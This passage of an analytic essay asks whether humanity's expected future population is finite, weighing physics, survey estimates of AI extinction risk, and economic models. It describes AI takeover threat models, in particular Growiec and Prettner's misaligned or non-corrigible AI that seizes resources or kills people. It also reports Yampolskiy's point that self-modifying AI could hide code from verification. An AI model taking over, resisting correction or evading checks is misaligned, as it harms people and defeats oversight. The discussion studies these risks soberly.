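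A second possibility is computation that never ends. In 1979, Freeman Dyson proposed that life in a universe that cools forever could have an unlimited number of thoughts on a finite supply of energy. Colder minds would think more slowly but use less energy for each thought. If their temperature fell as 1/t, where t is time, their rate of thinking would fall as 1/t and their rate of energy use as 1/t². Their total number of thoughts would then grow without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, while their total energy use would stay finite, like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. They would also need ever longer periods of hibernation to get rid of waste heat.

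Dyson's proposal fails if accelerating expansion gives the universe a minimum temperature, but it could work if the acceleration eventually faded. Even then, extinction risk could keep the expected number of thoughts finite, because each thought would take longer than the last. If the chance of survival fell as t^(−c), the expected thoughts in year t would fall as t^(−1−c), and their sum is finite for any c above zero. For the expectation to be infinite, the minds would therefore need to escape nearly all lasting danger as well as have unlimited resources.

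Sandberg and Manheim consider whether random fluctuations might occasionally assemble a working brain, known as a Boltzmann brain, long after the last stars have died. If so, there would be infinitely many of them in endless time. They argue that nothing we do could affect these brains, except perhaps an act that destroyed space itself. This makes our options easier to compare, since the same brains would exist whichever we chose. But if their lives counted, the expected population would still be infinite.

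Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is reasonable to assign a very small probability to laws of physics that permit infinite value, but they offer two reasons why this probability might not matter for decisions.

The first argument, from Sandberg and Manheim, is that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. Suppose someone gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 100 billion dollars. If he won, no bank statement or newspaper report could convince him, because a mistake or a delusion would always be more likely. Sandberg and Manheim put the smallest meaningful probability at about 1 in e^(10¹²³), based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe.

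Ignoring histories less likely than the limit would make some infinite expectations finite. For the doubling population, it would leave an expected total of about 10¹³² people. But a 0.1% chance that physics allows endless life is far above the limit, so this rule gives no reason to ignore it. The limit also depends on the physics in doubt, since laws that allowed unlimited storage would also allow unlimited evidence.

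Their second reason is that we need not be risk-neutral here. Someone who prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200 might still take the gamble if similar offers kept coming, because the wins and losses would even out. But the question of which laws of physics are true arises only once, so there are no other gambles to offset a loss. This may be a good reason not to let remote physical possibilities dominate a decision. However, accepting it means no longer ranking options by expected value, and the expected population is still infinite.

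The expected population can be finite only if the possibilities that would make it infinite have a probability of exactly zero. Some philosophers hold that only impossible claims should have zero probability, but Wilkinson describes two ways to resist this view. One is to assign some probability to the population exceeding any given number, but zero to any distribution with an infinite expectation.

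Even if we are sure that the number of future lives has some cap, the expected number can still be infinite if we give high caps too much probability. Suppose humanity always reaches the cap, but we don't know whether it is 10⁹³ lives, ten times that, a hundred times that, and so on. If each cap is a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected total is infinite. If each is a twentieth as likely, the expected total is only about twice 10⁹³.

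The other way is to say that evidence includes everything we know, and that anything incompatible with our knowledge has probability zero. Someone who knows the cap exists can then ignore the alternatives. But Wilkinson thinks we don't know that endless growth is impossible.

The history of the cap on reachable matter supports his caution. Astronomers discovered only in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Until then, a universe whose expansion slowed forever was a leading possibility, and in such a universe a civilisation could eventually reach an unlimited amount of matter. The discovery fits Sandberg and Manheim's observation that new physics tends to tighten limits. But the cap therefore depends on a recent discovery and on a prediction that the acceleration will never end.

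## Advanced AI as a single extinction danger

Some researchers fear that advanced AI will escape human control and kill everyone. If humanity faces this danger only once, when it first builds such AI, the danger reduces a finite expected population but can't make an infinite one finite unless extinction is certain.

### A one-time risk multiplies later years by 1 − p

Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction, and suppose the danger comes in year T. We can split the expected future population into two parts, both calculated as if the danger did not exist. A is the sum of N_tS_t for the years before T, and B is the sum for year T and every year after it. The danger leaves A unchanged. To be alive in year T or later, humanity must also have survived AI, so every term in B shrinks by the factor 1 − p. The expected total becomes

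A + (1 − p)B.

A has finitely many terms, so it is finite. If B is finite, the new total is finite too. If B grows past every number, so does any positive fraction of it, and the total is infinite for every p below 1. Only when p is exactly 1 does B disappear, which leaves A. If the danger is immediate, A is zero and the risk multiplies the whole total by 1 − p:

| Future after the danger | No AI danger | p = 10% | p = 90% |
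|---|---|---|---|
| Steady population, 0.1% yearly risk | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 1% growth, 1% yearly risk | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% growth, 0.9% yearly risk | infinite | infinite | infinite |

*Expected person-years as a multiple of the present population.*

A later danger reduces the expected total slightly less. If it came in 20 years, the steady population would have an expected total of 902 at p = 10% and 118 at p = 90%, because the first 20 years contribute about 20 either way. For the doubling population, a 90% risk cuts each period's contribution from a billion people to 100 million. At p = 99.9999%, each period would still add 1,000 people, and the total would still be infinite.

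Someone unsure about p can use its average, because the total falls linearly as p rises. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, its average is 25.5% and the factor is 1 − 0.255, or 0.745.

The calculation assumes that AI leaves B, the later total, unchanged if humanity survives it. If AI would instead multiply B by m, building it raises the expected total whenever p is below 1 − 1/m. For a steady population, an AI that cut the later yearly extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would make B ten times larger, so building it would raise the expected total at any p below 90%. If AI permanently ended all later extinction risk, B would be infinite, and building AI would raise the expected total at any p below 1.

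When B is infinite, a 10% risk of extinction is no better than a 90% risk in terms of expected value, but it is still better by stochastic dominance if all the futures that could follow are good.

### Published estimates of p

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, the group emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, belonging to researchers who had published in six leading venues the year before, and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power was 10%, and their mean estimate was 18.3%.

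A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes that round, which had 2,778 participants, 1,321 of whom answered this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question's wording, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline.

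People who repeat the result often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The difference between extinction and disempowerment is large for the expected population, because people who have lost control of their future still count towards it.

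The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. The 10% in the AI Impacts survey is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, but part of that gap must be because the survey question set no deadline and included disempowerment.

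In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so its probability is only an upper limit on the chance that AI suddenly kills everyone. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, concludes from these surveys that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are still worryingly high. Some of the institute's other questions concern harms that need not kill anyone. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

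*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites two other estimates. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, including one in ten for AI. The paper mistakenly describes the one-in-six figure as a risk of extinction alone.

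| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
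| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | – | about 3% |

Smaller surveys show the same spread. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and some declined to guess. In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

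Some people who work on AI safety have given higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would end several years sooner. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

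### Why these figures are weak evidence

Nobody can check these estimates against a record, because AI has never caused an extinction. The experts also disagree too much for any one number to represent them. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything, citing a 2022 chart of expert estimates spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%.

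The result also depends on who answers. About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Its staff think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Among people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event began.

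Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume machines would outperform humans at every task. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because an earlier report described it too briefly.

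Wording can change the answers greatly. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Results can also be misreported. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a long-running expert panel, first presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The figure was the panellists' average estimate of what share of the panel would later say that progress was rapid, and the institute corrected the description after criticism.

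Prediction sites give users poor incentives to forecast extinction risk accurately. A Metaculus user loses no points by wrongly forecasting that humanity will survive, because nobody would be left to deduct them.

The dispute over p matters less for the expected population than the size of a constant yearly risk. Weighting every respondent's estimate equally gives the mean, which is 18.3% in the latest AI Impacts survey. If disempowerment counts as extinction, that multiplies the later total by about 0.82. Raising p from 0.38% to 95% would divide the later total by only 20, while lowering a constant yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.001% would multiply it by 100 for a steady population.

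### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect competition to push companies and governments to hand decisions over to it, and they think the handover would be irreversible. The AI's goals would therefore have to be right the first time, which is the main reason to treat its arrival as a danger humanity faces once.

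They divide the future according to four questions, and give each a probability:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives
- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned with human flourishing
- p₄: if its goals are aligned at first, it is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct those goals when they later turn out to be harmful.

Extinction or permanent disempowerment follows if the AI is misaligned or not corrigible, so

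p = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With all four probabilities at one half, p is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also choose values that reproduce well-known people's public estimates, but warn that the values are only illustrations. For Elon Musk, they use 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 15%.

These two cases have similar values of p but very different probabilities of what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, where consumption grows by 20% or 30% a year. Only a takeover by aligned and corrigible AI leads to it. Its probability is 6% if all four values are one half, and 65% with the values they choose for Musk. If cornucopia would also support a much larger population, the expected total is far higher in the second case, so p alone is not enough to estimate it.

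In the cornucopia scenario, AI never poses an extinction risk, so the expected population would be infinite if there were no other dangers. In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner add a constant background risk from other causes, which keeps humanity's expected lifespan finite.

They describe five ways a takeover could go wrong. The AI might pursue a goal unrelated to human welfare and take the energy and materials people need to live. It might pursue a version of human welfare so narrow that it omits something essential, such as fresh water, or so broad that it includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that slowly raise the extinction risk, while an AI with fixed goals fails to respond. Or the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it completely, and they might not survive without it.

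All of these except the slow side effects can be single events. Some might happen long after the takeover, for instance when the AI invents the technology it needs to act on a mistaken goal. A delay increases A and reduces B, but the formula stays the same.

### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner then ask when a benevolent planner should build transformative AI. They measure the welfare of a person who consumes C as

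u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ shows how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If θ is below 1, it has no ceiling and eventually grows at a constant percentage.

Suppose consumption grows at a rate g and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ. If θ is below 1, welfare eventually grows in proportion to e^((1−θ)gt), while its weight shrinks as e^(−ρt). The total is then finite only if

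ρ > (1 − θ)g.

With θ at 0.7 and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, ρ must be above 9%. Without AI, at the assumed growth rate of 1.75% a year, ρ need only be a little over 0.5%. If θ is 1 or more, any positive ρ is enough.

Their ρ can include impatience. For someone who counts all lives equally and discounts only for extinction, ρ equals r − n, and for θ below 1 the condition is roughly r > n + (1 − θ)g. This is the threshold from the constant-rate model, with welfare per person growing at (1 − θ)g. If the population is steady, θ is 0.7 and AI drives growth of 30% a year, meeting the condition would require an extinction risk above about 9% a year forever.

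Growiec and Prettner's results for low θ show the effect of the factor 1 − p. With θ at 0.7, ρ at 3% and growth of 30%, total welfare is finite without AI and infinite in cornucopia, so the planner would build the AI as long as the chance of immediate extinction was below 100%. With ρ at 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without AI, so the planner would reject any AI that was certain to cause extinction, however late.

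They consider θ = 1.5 more realistic. With ρ at 3% and AI-driven growth of 30%, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least about 196 years after the takeover. If AI instead brought either immediate extinction or cornucopia, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. (One passage gives 0.0028% by mistake.) The two results are closely related because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 has only 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it all for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

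Without impatience, 196 years would be far too soon. If extinction were certain in that year, a steady population would have at most 196 years' worth of people, compared with an expected 1,000 years' worth at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a similar choice. In one example (explained for general readers in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*), AI brings rapid growth but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. People with logarithmic utility would run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for about 50 times as much consumption. If they then stop and the danger ends, those 40 years count as a single danger with p of about 33% for everyone who might live later.

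We can reproduce this result by assuming that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. After t years, welfare has risen from 6 to 6 + 0.1t, and the probability that people have survived is e^(−0.01t). Their product is highest after 40 years, when 6 + 0.1t equals 10. If the risk were 2% a year, 6 + 0.1t would have to equal 5, which is below its starting value of 6, so people would never start using AI. With θ at 2, the same method gives about four and a half years of use and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones likewise finds that people become far more cautious when θ is 2 or more.

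Growiec and Prettner's planner is much more cautious still. With θ at 2, it accepts a one-time risk of only about 0.001%. Most of the difference seems to come from the higher value they assume for life. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be worth living. With θ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's example. Using six in their formulas raises the acceptable one-time risk from 0.28% to about 16%, and the planner would accept certain extinction after 63 years instead of 196.

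Their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on a value of life that few people's choices would support. Their case for spending more on safety is stronger. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, while actual spending is close to zero.

Jones also finds that people with θ = 3 would accept a one-time extinction risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates, since dying from AI is no worse for an individual than dying from cancer. But extinction reduces the expected future population far more than cancer does, because births can offset cancer deaths but not extinction.

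### What counts as extinction

The estimates of p mostly concern humans, whereas the expected population includes every life that counts morally. A takeover that killed all humans could end in three ways:

| After human extinction | Population in the sum |
|---|---|
| No minds of any kind survive | Zero |
| AI minds with welfare survive | The number of AI minds |
| Machines survive but have no experiences | Zero |

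If machines without experiences survived, their economy might keep growing by 30% a year, but it would add nothing to the sum. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios don't settle which of these outcomes would follow, because an AI could take over without being conscious. Growiec and Prettner also count only human consumption as welfare, so their model gives a world full of happy AI minds the same value as an empty one.

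Let H be the expected later total if humans survive, M the later total if AI minds replace them, and s the chance that the surviving machines have welfare. The expected later total is then

(1 − p)H + psM.

Suppose H is 8 trillion person-years, the expected total for eight billion people at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and M is 10¹⁵ person-years, the expected total for digital minds that match a trillion humans at the same risk. With s at 10%, raising p, the chance of human extinction, from 10% to 90% increases the later expected total from about 1.7 × 10¹³ to about 9.1 × 10¹³.

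That comparison is biased against human survival because it assumes that digital minds exist only if humans die. If surviving humans also had a 10% chance of living alongside that many digital minds, H would be about 1.08 × 10¹⁴. The total would then be about 1.07 × 10¹⁴ at p = 10% and 1.01 × 10¹⁴ at p = 90%, so human extinction would reduce the expected population only slightly. Someone who holds the total view has to accept that extinction would be only slightly worse than survival if the AI minds' lives are as good as human ones. Any reason beyond lost welfare for thinking it wrong to kill eight billion people has to come from outside the total view.

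If AI successors are possible, the risk of human extinction may not be enough to keep the expected population finite. If M is infinite, the expected population is infinite whenever p and s are above zero, even if human extinction is certain. Keeping it finite then requires a limit on how far AI minds can multiply, or a lasting risk to them as well as to humans.

Growiec and Prettner think one AI may eventually dominate the others and run its copies on all available hardware. M could still be large, because copies with different experiences would each add person-years.

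Disempowerment is a separate case because humans survive it. Suppose the 10% median combines a 6% chance of extinction with a 4% chance that people live on under AI control in the same numbers. The danger then multiplies the expected population by 0.94 instead of 0.9, though the lives under AI control may have much less value.

Even an AI that cared about human welfare could change the size of the population. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total welfare might create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. An AI maximising average welfare would prefer a small population, and might use anything from birth control to killing to achieve it.

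## Advanced AI as a lasting yearly danger

Unlike a one-time danger, a lasting AI danger is one that survivors face again every year. If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, extinction is eventually certain. Such a danger can therefore make an infinite expected population finite, but only if the risk outweighs population growth.

### Converting a forecast into a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give the chance of catastrophe over a whole period. To compare it with yearly growth, let p be the chance of extinction over T years, and suppose that the danger comes at a constant yearly rate h. The chance of surviving all T years is e^(−hT), which must equal 1 − p, so

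h = −ln(1 − p)/T.

A 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year, a 50% risk is 0.7% and a 99% risk is 4.6%. Dividing 50% by 100 would give only 0.5% a year, which is too low. (The rate h is slightly higher than the yearly extinction risk r, but even at 4.6% the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point.)

| AI risk per century | Yearly rate | No growth | 0.1% growth | 1% growth | 13.6% growth | 30% growth |
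|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 950 | 18,500 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 50% | 0.7% | 145 | 169 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 99% | 4.6% | 22 | 23 | 28 | infinite | infinite |
| Rate needed for a finite total | – | above 0 | above 0.1% | above 1% | above 12.8% | above 26.2% |

*Expected person-years as a multiple of the present population, if risk and growth both last forever. The rates in the last row are ln(1 + n), rounded.*

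The two fastest growth rates come from the AI forecasts. One is 13.6% a year for digital minds, which would multiply their number tenfold in 18 years. The other is 30% a year, the higher of the growth rates for consumption in Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario. To offset endless growth of 30% a year, the danger from AI would have to reduce the chance of surviving a century to about 4 in a trillion. None of the published estimates for this century comes close to that.

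The yearly risk implied by a forecast depends on its deadline as much as its probability. A 10% risk within a decade is 1.05% a year, and if that yearly risk continued forever, it would just offset population growth of 1% a year. The same 10% spread over a century would offset growth of only 0.1%. A forecast with no deadline, such as the 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey, can't be converted to a yearly rate.

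Even a forecast of the danger from AI up to a given date leaves open whether the danger returns afterwards. If a steady population has a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% from other causes, its expected future total is 1,000 years' worth of the present population. A single 10% danger from AI reduces that total to 900 years' worth, while a danger that adds up to 10% in every century reduces it to about 490.

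The yearly danger from advanced AI can offset the growth of digital minds only if it threatens those minds as well as humans, for instance through wars between AI systems or a takeover by machines without experiences.

Any constant AI risk above zero keeps the expected total finite if the population's growth rate falls toward zero. If a population grew by 30% a year for 50 years and then held steady, with an AI risk of 10% per century throughout, the expected total would be about 450 million times the starting population, compared with 950 times if the population never grew. The total would also be finite for a population that grew forever with the cube of time.

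### A risk that rises with the number of minds

More people or more AI systems might mean more danger, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each person-year carries the same small chance, a, of ending everything. We can then count person-years in the order in which people live them and ignore the calendar. The first person-year is certain to happen, the second happens with probability 1 − a, the third with probability (1 − a)², and so on. The expected total is

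1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … = 1/a.

The growth rate doesn't appear in this sum, just as rolling a die until a six comes up takes six rolls on average however fast we roll. If the population shrinks so quickly that only a limited number of person-years could ever happen, the sum stops early and the total is below 1/a.

For example, if a is one in ten trillion, a world of eight billion people has a yearly extinction risk of 0.08%, and the expected total is ten trillion person-years.

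| Growth | Yearly risk today | Time until ten trillion person-years have passed | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 1,250 years | 10 trillion |
| 1% a year | 0.08% | about 260 years | 10 trillion |
| 30% a year | 0.08% | about 22 years | 10 trillion |

In each case, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Slower growth would let humanity last longer but would not increase the expected number of person-years, whereas halving a would double that number. The same calculation works for AI systems if a is the chance that a given system ends everything in a year of running.

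If a population grew by a constant percentage forever and its extinction risk rose without limit as it grew, the risk would eventually overtake the growth rate, and the expected total would be finite. Even a risk proportional to the logarithm of the population would be enough, so the risk need not be strictly proportional to the population itself. The side effects in Growiec and Prettner's scenario of rapid growth would also make the expected total finite if they kept adding to the risk.

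The proportional version is most plausible when one person acting alone could do the damage. If everyone could build a lethal pathogen, doubling the population would roughly double the number of potential attackers. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. He infers that the attackers lacked ability rather than persistence, and warns that AI may be supplying that ability by making specialist knowledge and biological design easier to obtain.

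The assumption that danger grows in proportion to numbers is less plausible for copies of a single AI. They share the same flaws, so a million copies of a safe system may be no more dangerous than one. A larger population also has more people working on vaccines and security, which could keep the danger from growing as fast as the population.

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), an early draft of the model that Thorstad later criticised, calls the balance between these forces a scale effect. As in the later version, the yearly risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. The model uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist. If society devotes a fixed share of its workers and researchers to safety, C and H grow at the same rate,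 and the risk is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power ε − β. As the economy grows, the risk rises without limit if ε − β is positive, stays constant if it is zero and falls exponentially toward zero if it is negative. The 1/a calculation is the case where output per person is constant and ε − β equals 1.

### Why the danger might last

Even if humanity survived the first advanced AI, people could still build another. After one company made a safe system, a less careful one might build something more powerful a decade later, when computers cost less. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding of the world keeps producing technologies with more power to damage it. He calls this a "fundamental recurring challenge" and sees AI as one instance, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

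The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument. AI systems will keep learning and will eventually modify themselves, and some people will want to misuse them. Guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more, because a mistake that caused extinction could not be corrected. Nobody has managed this with any complex program. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code outside the program that was checked.

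Even if all these steps are correct, they show only that the yearly risk never reaches zero. Extinction is certain only if the yearly risks also add up to infinity. If a risk of 0.1% a year fell steadily, halving every century, it would never reach zero, but humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving it forever.

Competition is a better reason to expect the risk to stop falling. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that markets reward dangerous capability more than protection against it. A company keeps much of the profit from a more powerful AI but would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. Safety research benefits rivals, other countries and future generations, none of whom pay for it. Voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen, so governments get little credit for preventing one. These incentives would remain after the first dangerous AI,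 so capability could stay ahead of protection for a long time.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can sometimes improve the outcome. The model is about the arrival of AGI, so it supports the claim of a lasting danger only if similar races follow, perhaps over each new generation of systems. It also gives some hope that the danger could end, since the right institutions might change the firms' incentives.

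*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an online essay, applies a similar argument to civilisation as a whole. Organisms, companies and politicians compete for offspring, profit and power, and success at any of these is only loosely related to whether civilisation survives. The essay adds that the conditions that let a civilisation survive for long are a tiny fraction of all possible conditions. This proves little by itself, since almost every way of assembling metal parts fails to produce an aircraft, but engineers don't choose at random. Competition matters more, because it may prevent people from looking for the conditions that let civilisation survive.

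### Whether richer societies would buy enough safety

Aschenbrenner makes the main counterargument, that people should be willing to give up more for safety as they become richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) works out under what conditions this would make the yearly risk fall fast enough for long-term survival.

In their model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky technologies. The yearly risk is proportional to

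A^α x^β

where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Better technology raises the risk directly in this version, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one.

In the model, the total risk stays below certainty only if four conditions hold:

- β must be greater than α. Society can then reduce the risk without consuming less, by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Otherwise the risk can fall only if consumption shrinks toward nothing.
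- Extra consumption must lose its value quickly enough, which means that θ, the measure of this used in Growiec and Prettner's welfare formula, must be above 1.
- Technology must keep advancing, and fast enough.
- Governments must choose the level of safety that best serves a planner who weighs consumption against survival. The planner may be impatient and care little about the distant future.

We can see the importance of θ by setting α to 1, β to 2, and both the growth of technology and the planner's discount rate to 2% a year:

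| θ | Yearly risk in the long run | Extinction certain? | Expected total for a steady population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | no | infinite |
| 1 | falls as 1/t | yes | infinite |
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% | yes | finite |

*Calculated from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, leaving out natural dangers.*

With θ at 1, the risk falls slowly enough that extinction is eventually certain, but fast enough that the expected total population is infinite. More generally, the long-run risk in this case is c/t, where c is the planner's discount rate divided by (β − α)g and g is the growth rate of technology. A steady population has a finite expected total only if c is above 1. A sufficiently impatient planner would therefore spend less on safety, and the expected total would be finite as a result.

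Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the values in the first row for a simulation in which the yearly risk is about 0.1% today. The planner gives up nothing for safety at first, and the risk rises for roughly another 25 years before it begins to fall. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Only about three percentage points of the 35% total risk come before the peak, because the yearly risk then takes well over a century to halve. Natural dangers would still end humanity eventually. If they posed a constant risk of one in 870,000 a year, the expected total for a steady population would be about 570,000 times its present size.

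The planner keeps buying more safety only while technology keeps advancing. If A grows as t^k instead of exponentially, the risk falls as t^(−κ), where

κ = k(β − α)(θ − 1)/(β + θ − 1)

and long-term survival is possible only if κ is above 1. (The paper's version of this condition has α − β where it needs β − α.) With the simulation's values, κ is k/5, so A must grow faster than the fifth power of time. If the speed of light eventually limited a steady population to output that grew with the cube of time, the risk would fall only as t^(−0.6). Extinction would then be certain and the expected total finite. So in this model, the same physical limits that slow population growth also prevent wealth from making people permanently safe.

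The assumption about governments is the weakest of the four. If people always gave up the same share of consumption, the risk in the simulation would rise by 2% a year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. The measures divide the risk by (1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. Humanity can survive only if k is below 1, so speeding up technology without speeding up safety can make extinction certain.

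Actual policy looks closer to this case than to the planner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who find that governments do far too little about existential risk even at ordinary discount rates. Leigh cites a study by Jones whose baseline calculation justifies spending over 8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if people care only about themselves. In 2020, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate for their purposes, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

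Rivalry between countries could also override the wealth effect. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest or falling behind, no matter how much they already consume. This motive is absent from the model because a single planner decides for everyone.

If AI systems already in use could cause extinction in any year, stopping development would leave that risk in place forever. Stopping would end the danger only if it comes solely from introducing new systems. In Jones's models, a given proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens, so slowing down only postpones the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that studies of the trade-off between growth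 and risk usually treat a halt as perfectly safe. They find that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high, because growth brings forward both technical solutions and the willingness to pay for them.

### How the danger could end

AI might itself remove the danger. A system that shared human aims could detect engineered pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It could lower the total risk without being perfectly safe. If it cut an existing risk of 0.1% a year to 0.01% but added 0.02% of its own, the expected total for a steady population would rise from 1,000 years' worth to about 3,300. The total would still be finite as long as the remaining risk stayed constant.

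Spreading through space would help only if the disaster were local or if cosmic expansion had already separated the settlements. Even then, settlers would probably have taken AI with them.

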